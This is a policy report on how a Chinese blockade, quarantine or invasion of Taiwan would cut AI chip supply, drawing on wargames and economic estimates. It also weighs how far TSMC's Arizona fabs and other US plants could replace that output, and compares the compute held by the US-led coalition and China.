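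American help might restore the electricity supply, but with heavy losses. In one CSIS game, China attacked ships offshore while American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys from Japan's southern islands. Electricity fell as low as 35 per cent of its normal level, then recovered fully by week 20. The losses included more than a hundred merchant ships, dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft, and there were thousands of casualties. So the fabs might face a long interruption even if the defence succeeded. If China also bombed the electrical grid, Taiwan would have great difficulty restoring power at all.

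Beijing could lift a blockade at any time, as it could a quarantine. The United States might break a blockade by force, but Taiwan could not do so alone. CSIS found pressure to escalate at every level of violence and concluded that a blockade would be damaging and risky for China.

### Invasion

Bloomberg expects an invasion to begin with a massive strike on Taiwan and possibly on nearby American forces, probably along with a blockade. Many military targets are close to industrial areas, so missiles could damage the fabs even if nobody aimed at them. Cyberattacks and cut undersea cables could interrupt the fabs' utilities, and engineers might refuse to work under fire. Any one of these would be enough to stop production. Wafers in process would also be at risk, because they need hundreds of steps under tightly controlled conditions.

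Before the blockade games, the same team ran an invasion game 24 times and published the results in January 2023. In most runs, American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces defeated the landing and Taiwan remained autonomous, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Such a victory would not restore the chip supply. Bloomberg thinks the fighting might plausibly last a few months, longer than the fabs could be expected to run without imports.

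No government could quickly reverse an invasion's effects on the fabs. Even if China stopped fighting or the United States defeated the Chinese landing force, neither government could quickly repair damaged fabs or bring back engineers who had left.

### The economic estimates

The main estimates of what these scenarios would cost are Bloomberg's February 2026 study and figures that the Institute for Economics and Peace (IEP), a research institute in Sydney, published on its website, Vision of Humanity. Both cover the first year, and Bloomberg assumes that the blockade or war lasts the whole year.

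| Loss in the first year | Blockade, Bloomberg | Blockade, IEP | War, Bloomberg | War, IEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 5.3% of GDP | 2.8% ($2.7 trillion) | 9.6% ($10.6 trillion) | $10 trillion |
| China | 8.9% | 7% | 11% | not given |
| Taiwan | 12.5% | nearly 40% | 40% | not given |
| United States | 3.2% | not given | 6.6% | not given |

The two studies estimate nearly the same loss from a war but very different losses from a blockade. Bloomberg's 5.3 per cent for a blockade comes to about $5.9 trillion, more than twice IEP's $2.7 trillion. Most of the difference lies outside China and Taiwan. IEP attributes $1.6 trillion of the loss to those two and $1.1 trillion to the rest of the world, while Bloomberg's estimate for the United States alone is about $1 trillion.

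Bloomberg's figure is high because Bloomberg assumes that companies can't replace Taiwan's chips, so a 60 per cent fall in the supply of one kind of chip cuts the output of every factory that needs it by 60 per cent. In its blockade scenario, production of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60 per cent, and production of cars and home electronics by 30 per cent. In its war scenario, production outside China falls by 75 per cent for advanced electronics and 65 per cent for cars and home electronics, because China also stops exporting its own chips and the fighting disrupts shipping. Stockpiles could make the real losses smaller, but if every industry that uses chips stopped completely, a war would cost over 15 per cent of world GDP.

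Bloomberg's estimate for Taiwan in a blockade looks far too low. If CSIS is right, manufacturing would stop after nine weeks, and an economy with a fifth of its electricity for the rest of the year would lose much more than an eighth of its output. IEP's estimate of 40 per cent is more believable, though even that may be too low for a complete blockade. Bloomberg expects that a real blockade would end well within a year.

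A third estimate, by the research firm Rhodium Group, is that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees* reports that this includes up to $1.6 trillion in lost revenue for industries that use chips. Revenue counts the same components again at each stage of production, so it isn't comparable with GDP.

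These totals are a poor measure of the effect on AI, because a shortage of car chips adds to the economic loss without affecting anyone's ability to train a model. Losing AI chips would hurt the coalition's data centres and China's to different degrees.

### What Hormuz showed

Until 2026, claims about how the world would respond to a closed strait were based mostly on exercises and models. Then the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. According to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026), the closure cut off supplies of oil, gas, fertiliser and industrial chemicals, and the International Monetary Fund warned of a possible global recession.

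Iran did not have to attack every ship to deter shipping. When the risk rises, insurers can raise premiums or exclude a route, and shipowners and lenders then decide the voyage isn't worth it. Kajee (2026), in *China can make the global market blockade Taiwan*, argues that China could use the same mechanism, since its coast guard would only need to make the journey expensive and legally uncertain enough for shipping companies to stay away. Commercial shippers already generally avoided the area during China's missile exercises around Taiwan in August 2022.

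This makes a quarantine easier to start but harder to control. The CSIS scenarios depend on shipping companies following Chinese rules and continuing to sail. If insurers withdrew instead, gas tankers would stop arriving, and the fabs would face the same power shortage as in a blockade, even if Beijing did not want that. China could not make London insurers resume cover, even if it announced that it had ended its inspections.

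China would also suffer more from a panic than Iran did. Nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, more than half of all trade through the strait. A quarantine would become expensive for China if it frightened ships away from Chinese ports, so Beijing would have good reason to keep the operation mild, at least at first.

Hormuz is a weaker guide to how governments would respond to a quarantine. The United States was already at war with Iran, whereas a quarantine is meant to avoid war. Even so, American military power did not keep the strait open. In late April Washington was still looking for a way out, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. China has nuclear weapons and a far stronger navy than Iran's, so there is little reason to expect a quicker solution at Taiwan.

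The comparison with Hormuz also fails because chips are harder to replace than oil. Oil from one country can usually replace oil from another, and many governments store it. Chips are difficult to stockpile, and a company that changes supplier may have to redesign its software and obtain new certification, as Chatham House points out. However, ships can avoid the Taiwan Strait more easily than Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. UDN's *專家推演台海危機4大情境* describes an exercise by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in which tankers bound for Japan detoured through Indonesia, adding about 1,800 kilometres and three days. Such a detour helps Japan import oil, but it would not help fabs in Taiwan if the island itself were closed off.

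### Whether China could run captured fabs

TSMC's former chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories "not operable". He had an interest in saying so, since the claim might discourage an attack, but the technical case for it is strong. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), a Baker Institute paper, describes TSMC as the end of a supply chain that runs almost entirely through the United States and its allies. TSMC depends on ASML's lithography machines, American or British design software, and photoresists (light-sensitive coatings) and specialty chemicals from a handful of mostly Japanese suppliers.

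China would capture the machines but not the services that keep them working. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, suggest that ASML's most advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without skilled supervision. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, even suggest that dependence on ASML could deter a war. If the suppliers left, captured fabs might produce some chips from materials in stock, and Chinese engineers could learn something from the machines. But replacing each foreign input would take China years, as its efforts to build advanced fabs at home have shown.

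The workforce is harder still to capture. Much of what TSMC knows about keeping defects low exists only in its engineers' experience. They could flee, refuse to work or work badly. Soldiers can force engineers to turn up at the fab, but can't easily tell whether they are doing their best. Collins and Erickson think even a little "quiet quitting" could devastate output, because chipmaking leaves so little room for error.

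Taiwan could also disable the fabs itself. In 2021 the political scientists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy them if China invaded. The threat is meant to make Taiwan less attractive to invade, and destroying the fabs would keep them from China.

Yadav and Reason reject the idea that Taiwan should deter an invasion by threatening to destroy its fabs. They argue that China wants Taiwan mainly for political reasons, so losing the fabs probably wouldn't stop it. The threat would also be hard to believe, because Taiwan would have to destroy the core of its own economy. If Washington recommended the plan, Taiwanese might conclude that American help wasn't coming. And once the fabs were gone, the United States would have less reason to fight for the island. The objection about China's motives seems the strongest, especially now that TSMC refuses most advanced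 Chinese orders and China can hardly use the industry it would be losing.

These objections apply to the threat as a deterrent. Destroying the fabs would still deny them to China, but so would much less damage. Yadav and Reason prefer quiet sabotage of key equipment as a last resort. Photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, are one possible target, because making them takes electron beams, lasers and chemicals that are easy to tamper with. Taiwan's former intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, similarly said that China might capture the golden hen but would get no golden eggs. Sabotage is more credible than demolition because a few employees could carry it out late in a war, when Taiwan had little left to lose.

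An evacuation of engineers looks less practical. Somebody would have to identify the engineers the fabs can't run without and get them off an island under attack, and the engineers would have to agree to go. Yadav and Reason think this unlikely. They also doubt that other countries would maintain sanctions for long, because the sanctions would damage those countries' own economies. If they are right, the cutoff of foreign supplies is less reliable than it first appears, although the fabs would still have lost staff and been damaged by sabotage.

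### Control without a war

Nearly all of these obstacles come from war, but Collins and Erickson describe a scenario without one, set in 2027. China holds intermittent live-fire exercises around Taiwan for three months. It makes ships and aircraft stop in China for inspection, and many insurers tell shippers to stay away. But Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments and the fuel for the fabs' power plants are safe.

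Taiwan's other industries suffer, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51 per cent of the company. If TSMC and the government in Taipei accept, China will protect traffic to the island. Otherwise the exercises may continue for months.

China would gain an undamaged industry with its staff still in place. Washington could ban toolmakers from supplying it, but Collins and Erickson doubt that allies and American companies would comply, because they would still need TSMC's chips. They compare the situation to the West's reluctance to block Russian oil exports after the invasion of Ukraine, and they consider TSMC several times more important to the world economy. Beijing could also keep selling chips to American customers, who would then lobby against a confrontation.

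Collins and Erickson themselves call this a low-probability scenario. Employees might resist a Chinese owner just as they might resist an invader. American investors hold a large part of TSMC's shares, so American courts and regulators could try to freeze a forced sale. Taiwan's government could take a "golden share", which would let it veto any takeover. China could still maintain the pressure, but these obstacles would make a legally tidy purchase difficult.

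The scenario's main weakness, though, is that it requires suppliers to cooperate indefinitely. An advanced fab constantly needs chemicals, spare parts and service, and it needs new machines for each new node. Bloomberg notes that Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan if China took over the island's chip industry. That would be painful, because TSMC also makes chips for phones, computers and cars. But if the supplying countries were willing to accept that disruption, they could stop a Chinese-owned TSMC from moving to new nodes and eventually from producing chips at all.

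Coercion therefore gives China its best chance of obtaining a working TSMC, a much better one than invasion. *Annexation of Taiwan* (Collins and Erickson, 2024) also treats the capture of intact industry as a central aim of Chinese coercion. The coalition would need to decide in advance whether to cut off a TSMC that was still supplying coalition members. If it hesitated, China could have months of production from the world's best fabs, and perhaps use them to fill orders that American rules now forbid.

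### How long recovery would take

Estimates of recovery range from months to decades, mainly because they describe different things. If the fabs survive a blockade but stand idle, Bloomberg thinks exports could take months to resume. Even a fab that restarted the day the blockade ended would need about 16 weeks to make and ship new AI processors. Chips that were nearly finished when the blockade began could leave sooner.

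An estimate of months may also be optimistic for full output. Engineers would have to check and recalibrate thousands of machines that had stood without stable power, and they would probably lose many half-finished wafers. Power stations would need fuel before any of this could start. But if the workforce was still there and foreign suppliers returned, restarting production would not require building a new factory.

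If war damaged the fabs, recovery would take years. Collins and Erickson expect a coercive unification to disrupt technology supply chains "for years to come", even without assuming that missiles hit the fabs. A destroyed fab would take several years to replace, and ASML would have to build new lithography machines for it. The new plant would need experienced staff to reach TSMC's yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work). If the engineers had fled or died, others would have to relearn much of what they knew by trial and error, and it would not be surprising if this took a decade.

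Chatham House gives the longest estimate, saying that alternative sources of semiconductor supply will take decades to build. That estimate is for diversifying the whole electronics supply chain in peacetime, when governments and companies are short of money and can buy cheaper Taiwanese chips. After a war they would have far more reason to spend, and they could start with existing plants outside Taiwan.

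## How far fabs in the United States replace Taiwan

TSMC has promised to spend $265 billion on chip plants near Phoenix, Arizona, and one of them already makes processors for AI chips. If Taiwan's fabs stopped tomorrow, the site would help the coalition very little at first, because most of its AI processors go to Taiwan for packaging. That should change around the end of the decade, though many of the promised plants don't yet have an opening date.

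### What TSMC makes and plans in Arizona

The table shows the site at the end of November 2026. N4 belongs to the 5-nanometre family, and A16 is a version of the 2-nanometre N2 process that supplies power from the back of the chip.

| Plant | Process | State of work | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | N4 | In production | Since the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Fab 2 | N3 | Built, with machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
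| Fab 3 | N2 and A16 | Under construction, first machines due in September 2027 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Fab 4 | N2 and A16 | Early work on the site | No date |
| Fabs 5 and 6 | Newer than A16 | Groundbreaking for the site's fifth phase planned for 4 December 2026 | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | TSMC was applying for permits in January 2026 | No firm date, probably 2028 or later |
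| Second packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Planned | No date |
| Four or more further plants | N2 and newer, and packaging | Announced in July 2026 | No date |

TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) lists the processes for the first six fabs. TSMC first announced that the second fab would open in 2026, later changed the date to 2028, and then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By October 2026 it was promising the third quarter of that year, 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

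Machines will start arriving at the third fab in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The second fab needs roughly a year to go from that stage to volume production, so the third could plausibly reach volume production in 2028. UDN also gives 2028 as the earliest year.

The newest promises are the least specific. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company's chairman, C.C. Wei, added $100 billion to the Arizona plan for "four or more" plants, a count that includes both wafer fabs and packaging plants. He said he had no firm schedule because the pace would depend on the market.

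The fab already in operation seems to work well. Wei said in January that its defect rate was almost equal to Taiwan's. Its customers include Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026), so AI chips are only part of its output. TSMC can also afford the higher costs. It expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later, and that margin was 66 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

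TSMC is considering Texas for its next expansion, and *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* (Mencinger, 2026) describes further growth in Arizona as a lower priority for now. The company has applied for a local tax break on a $22.6 billion plant in Brazos County. The application does not commit TSMC to building the plant, which would not open until 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*.

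### What "around 30 per cent" refers to

Wei said in July 2025 that "around 30%" of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would be in Arizona. That figure describes the six-fab plan once TSMC has finished it, and it leaves out N3 and N4, the processes behind most of the AI chips now in use. People sometimes wrongly repeat it as if the United States would soon make 30 per cent of all TSMC's chips. An analyst asked in January 2026 when Arizona would reach 30 per cent, or even 20, and Wei talked about permits and a new piece of land but gave no year.

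A rough calculation suggests that TSMC's Arizona fabs could reach about 30 per cent of the company's projected 2028 N2 capacity in the 2030s. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* estimates that TSMC will be able to process about 90,000 N2 wafers a month by the end of 2026, nearly all of them in Taiwan, and reports that the company wants to increase this by 70 per cent a year through 2028. That would give about 260,000 wafers a month, 30 per cent of which is 78,000. Four of the six planned Arizona fabs would use N2 or something newer. If each processed 20,000 wafers a month, which is typical for such a plant, together they would process 80,000.

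The 30 per cent claim holds if all four fabs are running at full capacity and TSMC's total capacity stops growing after 2028. In 2028, probably at most one of the four will be running, which would put Arizona's share below 8 per cent. The extra $100 billion might raise the eventual share, but TSMC is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, and five or six in all other countries combined.

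### Why a new fab takes years

TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by July 2025, and it will start volume production there about two years later. Most of the cost of a fab, and much of the time needed to get it running, comes after the building is finished.

According to the Texas application, TSMC would spend $8.6 billion on buildings from 2027 to 2029. It would start buying machines in 2029 and spend about 65 per cent of the $14 billion equipment budget in 2030. Production would begin in 2031 and reach full scale in 2032. Before the machines can run, builders have to install cleanrooms and systems that supply power and very pure water and gases. Engineers then calibrate the machines, process test wafers and look for defects until enough of the chips work for customers to approve them.

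Fabs are usually estimated to take two to three years to build and another year or two to reach full output. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production.

A government in an emergency could waive permits and pay for night shifts, but it could not quickly get more lithography machines. ASML builds a limited number, and every chipmaker would want them at once. A fab that the coalition started after losing Taiwan would probably produce nothing useful for at least two years. Until then, the coalition would have only the fabs that already had their machines.

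### From an Arizona wafer to a finished AI chip

Suppose Nvidia orders a batch of Blackwell processors from TSMC's first Arizona fab. In October 2025, the two companies showed the first Blackwell wafer made there.

A fab needs photomasks for each chip design, and TSMC makes most of its masks in Taiwan. Without Taiwan, the Arizona fab could keep using the masks it already had, but it would need another source of masks for new designs. TSMC's Texas application includes a mask shop inside the fab, which Tom's Hardware takes as a sign that the plant is meant to operate independently.

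Chemicals are an easier problem. Wei said in January 2025 that TSMC was shipping sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and then trucking it to Arizona, because American suppliers charged much more. Price is the only obstacle, so the company could switch to American suppliers. The specialty chemicals from Japan don't need to pass through Taiwan.

In a war, fabs in Arizona should be easier to supply than fabs in Taiwan, because spare parts and machine service don't depend on Taiwan. But a fab in America still depends on China for rare earths, the metals that go into magnets and other machine parts. TSMC has begun asking equipment makers about designs that use less of these metals, in case China restricts exports, according to a Reuters report cited by Observer.

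The people and knowledge are harder to replace. In 2024 about half of the roughly 2,200 employees at TSMC's Arizona site had come from Taiwan, according to The New York Times. They would be safe in Arizona, and most could presumably keep working, but losing their colleagues in Taiwan would do more damage. TSMC develops its processes in Hsinchu, and Tom's Hardware describes a central control system that spreads recipes, machine settings and solutions to defects across its large fabs. Arizona could probably keep making N4 chips without Hsinchu, but engineers would solve new problems more slowly, and fabs that were still starting up would suffer most. TSMC plans a research centre in Arizona but has not said when it will open.

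The wafer takes two or three months to finish and is then flown to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC has 11 advanced packaging plants on the island and none in America. Wei told investors in July that scarce packaging was already limiting his customers' growth. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Peoria, a suburb of Phoenix, and expects to start production in early 2028. TSMC agreed in 2024 to use Amkor's services in Arizona, which could allow wafers to be packaged in the state before TSMC's own packaging plant opens.

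The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. SK Hynix plans to package some of this memory in Indiana from 2028, but the memory dies would still come from Korea. The memory suppliers depend on Taiwan too. Micron is American but does much of its memory work on the island, and SK Hynix's newest generation, HBM4, uses a base chip made by TSMC. Older generations don't use that chip, so Korean companies could continue to make them.

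The last stage is the easiest to move. Foxconn and other Taiwanese companies already assemble servers in Mexico and the United States.

### The first year without Taiwan

TSMC does not publish how many wafers its first Arizona fab processes. It originally planned for 20,000 a month. Tom's Hardware reports that capacity has grown 1.8 times in 2026, so that target is a reasonable guess for the start of 2027.

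A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of the one in an H100, and perhaps 40 of them would work. On these assumptions, this single American fab could make 800,000 processors a month, or nearly 10 million a year, if Apple and every other customer gave up their share. By comparison, Huawei's entire output for 2026 equals about 880,000 H100s.

Very few of the dies made in Arizona would become finished chips in the first year. If Taiwan's plants stopped in January 2027, TSMC would have no advanced packaging elsewhere. Amkor and Samsung do similar work in South Korea, and Intel does it in New Mexico and Malaysia, but they would have to buy more equipment and adapt to designs made for TSMC's lines. If they took six months to prepare and could then package a tenth of what Arizona made, they would finish about 480,000 chips by the end of the year. The six months and the tenth are both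 guesses. Anything from 200,000 to a million H100-equivalents seems possible, most in the second half of the year.

The coalition could store millions of the remaining processors as unpackaged dies, as chip companies often do, until Amkor and TSMC opened their American packaging plants. It would then get a large delivery of chips in the second or third year, if Korea could supply the memory.

However, Arizona could not yet make every current design. Nvidia's Rubin generation uses a 3-nanometre process, so it could not be made there until the second fab starts production. That fab would add little during 2027, since wafers that enter it in the third quarter would become finished chips only around the end of the year. Nvidia would have to go back to Blackwell for the first year.

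If TSMC keeps to its dates, by a cutoff in 2030 it would have three fabs and at least one large packaging plant running in the Phoenix area, and these would keep supplying finished chips from the first month. Their capacity would still be smaller than the capacity lost in Taiwan, and whether it was enough would depend on how much compute each side already owned.

### Samsung and Intel

Two other companies can make advanced processors in the United States. Samsung has built a fab in Taylor, Texas, for 2-nanometre chips, and in July 2025 Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips from it over several years. Intel makes chips with its most advanced process, 18A, at Fab 52 in Chandler, Arizona. Tom's Hardware puts that fab's full capacity at around 40,000 wafers a month, twice the capacity originally planned for TSMC's first Arizona fab.

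An American customer could not simply send its TSMC designs to another foundry. Each foundry has its own transistors and design rules, so engineers must largely redo the physical layout, test it and correct it. Wei told investors in January that a customer needs two to three years to learn a new process and design a product for it, and another one or two to increase production. He was answering questions about TSMC's competitors, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty. Customers would also work much faster if TSMC's main fabs had stopped, but even half his total of three to five years would extend past the first year of a crisis.

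Intel has little experience with outside customers. Its foundry division took in $17.8 billion in 2025, and only $307 million of that came from other companies, mostly for packaging. In an emergency, Intel's packaging may be more useful than its chipmaking. Customers have shown interest in its EMIB-T, an alternative to TSMC's CoWoS, and Wei said he would welcome it because it would relieve the shortage. Intel could in principle package a processor from TSMC's Arizona fab without a complete redesign of the silicon.

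Samsung can make both processors and high-bandwidth memory, which no other company does on a large scale. But its research and its memory plants are in South Korea. A coalition that turned to Samsung would depend less on Taiwan and more on another country within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles.

Elon Musk's planned Terafab in Texas is much less certain. He wants a test chip in mid-2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, a schedule that would be very hard for a company with no record in chipmaking to meet. TSMC has discussed using some of the capacity, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any shared factory, and Musk says Terafab will operate independently.

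### The January 2026 trade agreement

The United States and Taiwan announced a trade agreement on 15 January 2026 that rewards Taiwanese companies for moving production. The companies are to invest $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI industries, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, the United States agreed to a general tariff of 15 per cent on Taiwanese goods.

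While a Taiwanese company builds a fab in America, it may import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the special tariffs on semiconductors. Once the fab is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month without these tariffs during construction and 30,000 afterwards. This gives TSMC a reason to keep starting new projects, but the allowances are also based on the assumption that most of the chips will still come from Taiwan.

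US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of moving 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who led the negotiations, called that impossible. The industry has grown over decades into a dense network of suppliers, and she said Taiwan would keep expanding it at home.

TSMC announced its extra $100 billion six months after the agreement. Wei attributed it to demand from American customers, which is believable in a year when the company could not make enough chips. A federal tax credit may also have mattered. It refunds 35 per cent of qualifying spending on a fab if construction begins before the end of 2026, and that deadline might explain why TSMC planned one groundbreaking for December and filed for another site in November.

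### Taiwan's rule on its newest processes

Taiwan's chip companies need government approval for large foreign investments, and the government wants the newest processes to stay on the island. Officials long described the policy as "N-1", meaning that an overseas fab had to be at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. In late 2025 they began to speak of "N-2", or two generations.

Whether the second Arizona fab complies with the N-2 rule depends on which process officials count from. When the fab opens in 2027, it will make N3, one generation behind N2, which will be the newest process in volume production in Taiwan. A strict reading of the rule would forbid that. If officials count from A14, which TSMC is developing for 2028, N3 is two generations behind and complies. TSMC's plans to make N2 in Arizona also need a generous reading, so the government probably does not intend the rule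 in its strictest form.

Being a generation behind matters less for AI chips than for phone chips. Nvidia kept to the 5-nanometre family for Blackwell, even though TSMC had already introduced 3 nanometres. An American fab one generation behind Taiwan could therefore make competitive AI chips. The proposed Texas fab would also be about a generation behind when it opened in 2031, because TSMC's A14 process should have been in production for about three years by then.

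The rule could do more harm to the coalition over time. If research stays in Hsinchu, losing Taiwan would leave the American fabs with only the processes they already run. That might be tolerable during a halt, since the coalition would not be trying to train better models.

### Physical and cyber attacks

The Arizona fabs are, for practical purposes, safe from the kind of bombardment that threatens Taiwan's. Taiwan is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at the narrowest point, and China has many missiles with that range. Phoenix is roughly 10,000 kilometres away. China could reach it with intercontinental missiles, and the Pentagon has said that China may be developing conventionally armed ones. But the United States might mistake such a launch for a nuclear attack, and even a conventional strike on an American city would lead to a far larger war than the one assumed in most plans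 for taking Taiwan.

Distance protects fabs in the United States much less against cyberattacks. In August 2018 a variant of the WannaCry virus stopped several TSMC fabs in Taiwan after staff connected a new machine without checking it properly. TSMC took about three days to recover and first estimated the loss at 3 per cent of the quarter's revenue. Nobody had aimed that virus at TSMC, and a government that prepared an attack for years and timed it for the start of a war could presumably do more damage.

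China also appears to be preparing attacks on the services that fabs need, which may be the most serious threat to a chip plant. In February 2024 American security agencies warned that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies believed the group wanted to be able to disrupt these companies during a crisis.

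Accidents have shown how easily a fab can be stopped. A winter storm in February 2021 cut the power to Samsung's older fab in Austin, Texas, and the plant needed more than a month to return to normal. The technology journalist Tim Culpan reported that in September 2025 a power failure at a company supplying gases to TSMC's Arizona fab stopped production at the fab for at least several hours, and that TSMC had to throw away thousands of wafers. Backup supplies can limit such losses, but TSMC's Phoenix site alone may eventually need 1.9 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as two nuclear reactors produce, which is too much for a fab to cover with its own generators.

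TSMC, Intel and Amkor will also have their main Arizona operations in the same desert metropolitan area, with related power and water supplies. TSMC started N2 production in two Taiwanese cities so that an earthquake or a power failure in one would not stop the other. A Texas fab would offer some of the same protection, though not before 2031. TSMC expects to open a water-recycling plant in 2028 that will let the Arizona site reuse at least 90 per cent of its water, which should help with drought and with attacks on the local water system.

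### Theft and insiders

China could gain from an American fab without damaging it, by stealing the methods that give TSMC high yields and passing them to SMIC. That would weaken chip denial even if no chips were smuggled out of Arizona.

TSMC sued SMIC in 2003 for taking its trade secrets, partly by hiring its former employees, and SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million. TSMC sued again in 2006. In 2009 a California jury found against SMIC, which then agreed to pay TSMC $200 million and give it a share of SMIC's stock.

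American prosecutors accused Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, and the Taiwanese foundry UMC of stealing memory designs from Micron. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid $60 million, but an American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024 for lack of evidence.

Some alleged leaks of TSMC's secrets involve Japanese and American companies rather than Chinese ones. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets of TSMC's N2 process. The prosecutors said a former TSMC engineer had obtained the secrets to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, win business. In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a retired senior vice president who had joined Intel, and said he had probably taken secrets with him. Intel denied the allegation.

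In most of these cases, the technology allegedly leaked through someone with legitimate access, so fencing off a fab in Arizona would give only limited protection. A second set of fabs also means that more people know the process and more suppliers visit. American courts and counter-intelligence agencies can investigate them, but Taiwan also has strict laws against such theft, and it is hard to say which country would catch more thieves.

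SMIC could learn something about materials and defect control from stolen methods, and perhaps get more working chips from each wafer, but it could not simply copy an Arizona fab without extreme ultraviolet machines.

Sabotage requires even less knowledge, since a hostile employee in Phoenix could contaminate wafers or alter machine settings. Background checks and close monitoring would catch some saboteurs, but they would also slow down a plant that depends on foreign engineers and on visits from many suppliers.

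### What American fabs would do for a halt

The main advantage of an American fab in a halt is that it is under American jurisdiction. BIS would not have to rely on the foreign direct product rule, because American officials could enter the plant with a court order, read the production records and stop a shipment at the gate. China could not use a quarantine to make the Arizona fabs accept Chinese orders. If China took control of TSMC, the US government could place the company's American subsidiary under separate management.

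Inspectors would also have fewer places to watch. A large AI processor needs its own masks and takes up a lot of silicon, so inspectors could estimate roughly how many processors a fab could make by counting the wafers made for each design. The packaging plant would provide a better check, since it joins each processor to its high-bandwidth memory.

For now, processors made in Arizona go to Taiwan for packaging. Inspectors would have to count them as they leave Arizona, enter Taiwan and leave again, and trust the records of several companies. Packaging the chips in Arizona would let inspectors follow them from blank wafer to finished product in one metropolitan area. This makes the packaging plants more important to a halt than their small share of TSMC's spending suggests.

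Having the fabs in one jurisdiction also makes trust harder. The United States could restart AI development with chips from its own fabs, and its allies could do little to stop it. They would have more confidence if their own inspectors worked in the plants alongside American ones. China, outside the agreement, would have no inspectors there, and its main rival would gain a supply of chips that China could neither check nor blockade. Some people also worry that this supply would give the United States less reason to defend Taiwan.

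A halt might also slow the construction that makes Arizona useful. Wei has promised to build according to market demand, and much of that demand comes from companies competing to train and sell better AI. If the coalition stopped training new models, those companies would probably order fewer chips, and TSMC might postpone the fabs that don't yet have dates, perhaps even the packaging plants. If the coalition wanted those plants as insurance against losing Taiwan, it would then have to pay for capacity that its own policy had made less profitable.

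## Which side loses more compute if Taiwan's output stops

If Taiwan's fabs stopped in January 2027, the coalition would lose at least 98 per cent of the AI chips it could otherwise expect to add that year, while China would lose perhaps a third of its own, much smaller supply. The coalition would still have roughly nine times as much compute as China, because chips already in data centres would keep working. How long that lead would last depends on how fast each side can make chips without Taiwan, and above all on how fast Chinese companies can make high-bandwidth memory.

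### Stock and flow

A simple model is enough to compare the two sides:

Compute at the end of a year = compute at the start × (1 − share of chips that wear out) + new chips

A country that starts with 100 chips, loses 15 percent of them in a year and buys 60 more ends the year with 145. Without the deliveries, it would have 85 after one year and still have 44 after five years at the same rate of loss.

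A large stock of chips therefore protects a country for years, but the stock stops growing almost at once. American companies have depended on that growth. The world's data centres will probably receive more AI compute in 2026 than they held at the start of the year, and TSMC made nearly all of it. China has far fewer chips, but Chinese fabs make a rising share of its new ones, and a war over Taiwan would not necessarily stop those fabs.

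### How much compute each side has

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, mainly from customs records, that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the shares at 75 and 15 per cent, but only for a dataset of 500 large systems. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China around 11 per cent, measured by the electricity the chips use. This probably overstates China's share, since Huawei's chips need more power to do the same arithmetic.

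Converting shares into numbers of chips requires a world total. Epoch AI estimated that the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025 were roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a total of 22 million. Nvidia should add about 23 million in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's own AI chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, double the second quarter's figure, so Google might add 5 million over the year. If Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers add another 3 million, the world would have about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and the American share would be 38 million.

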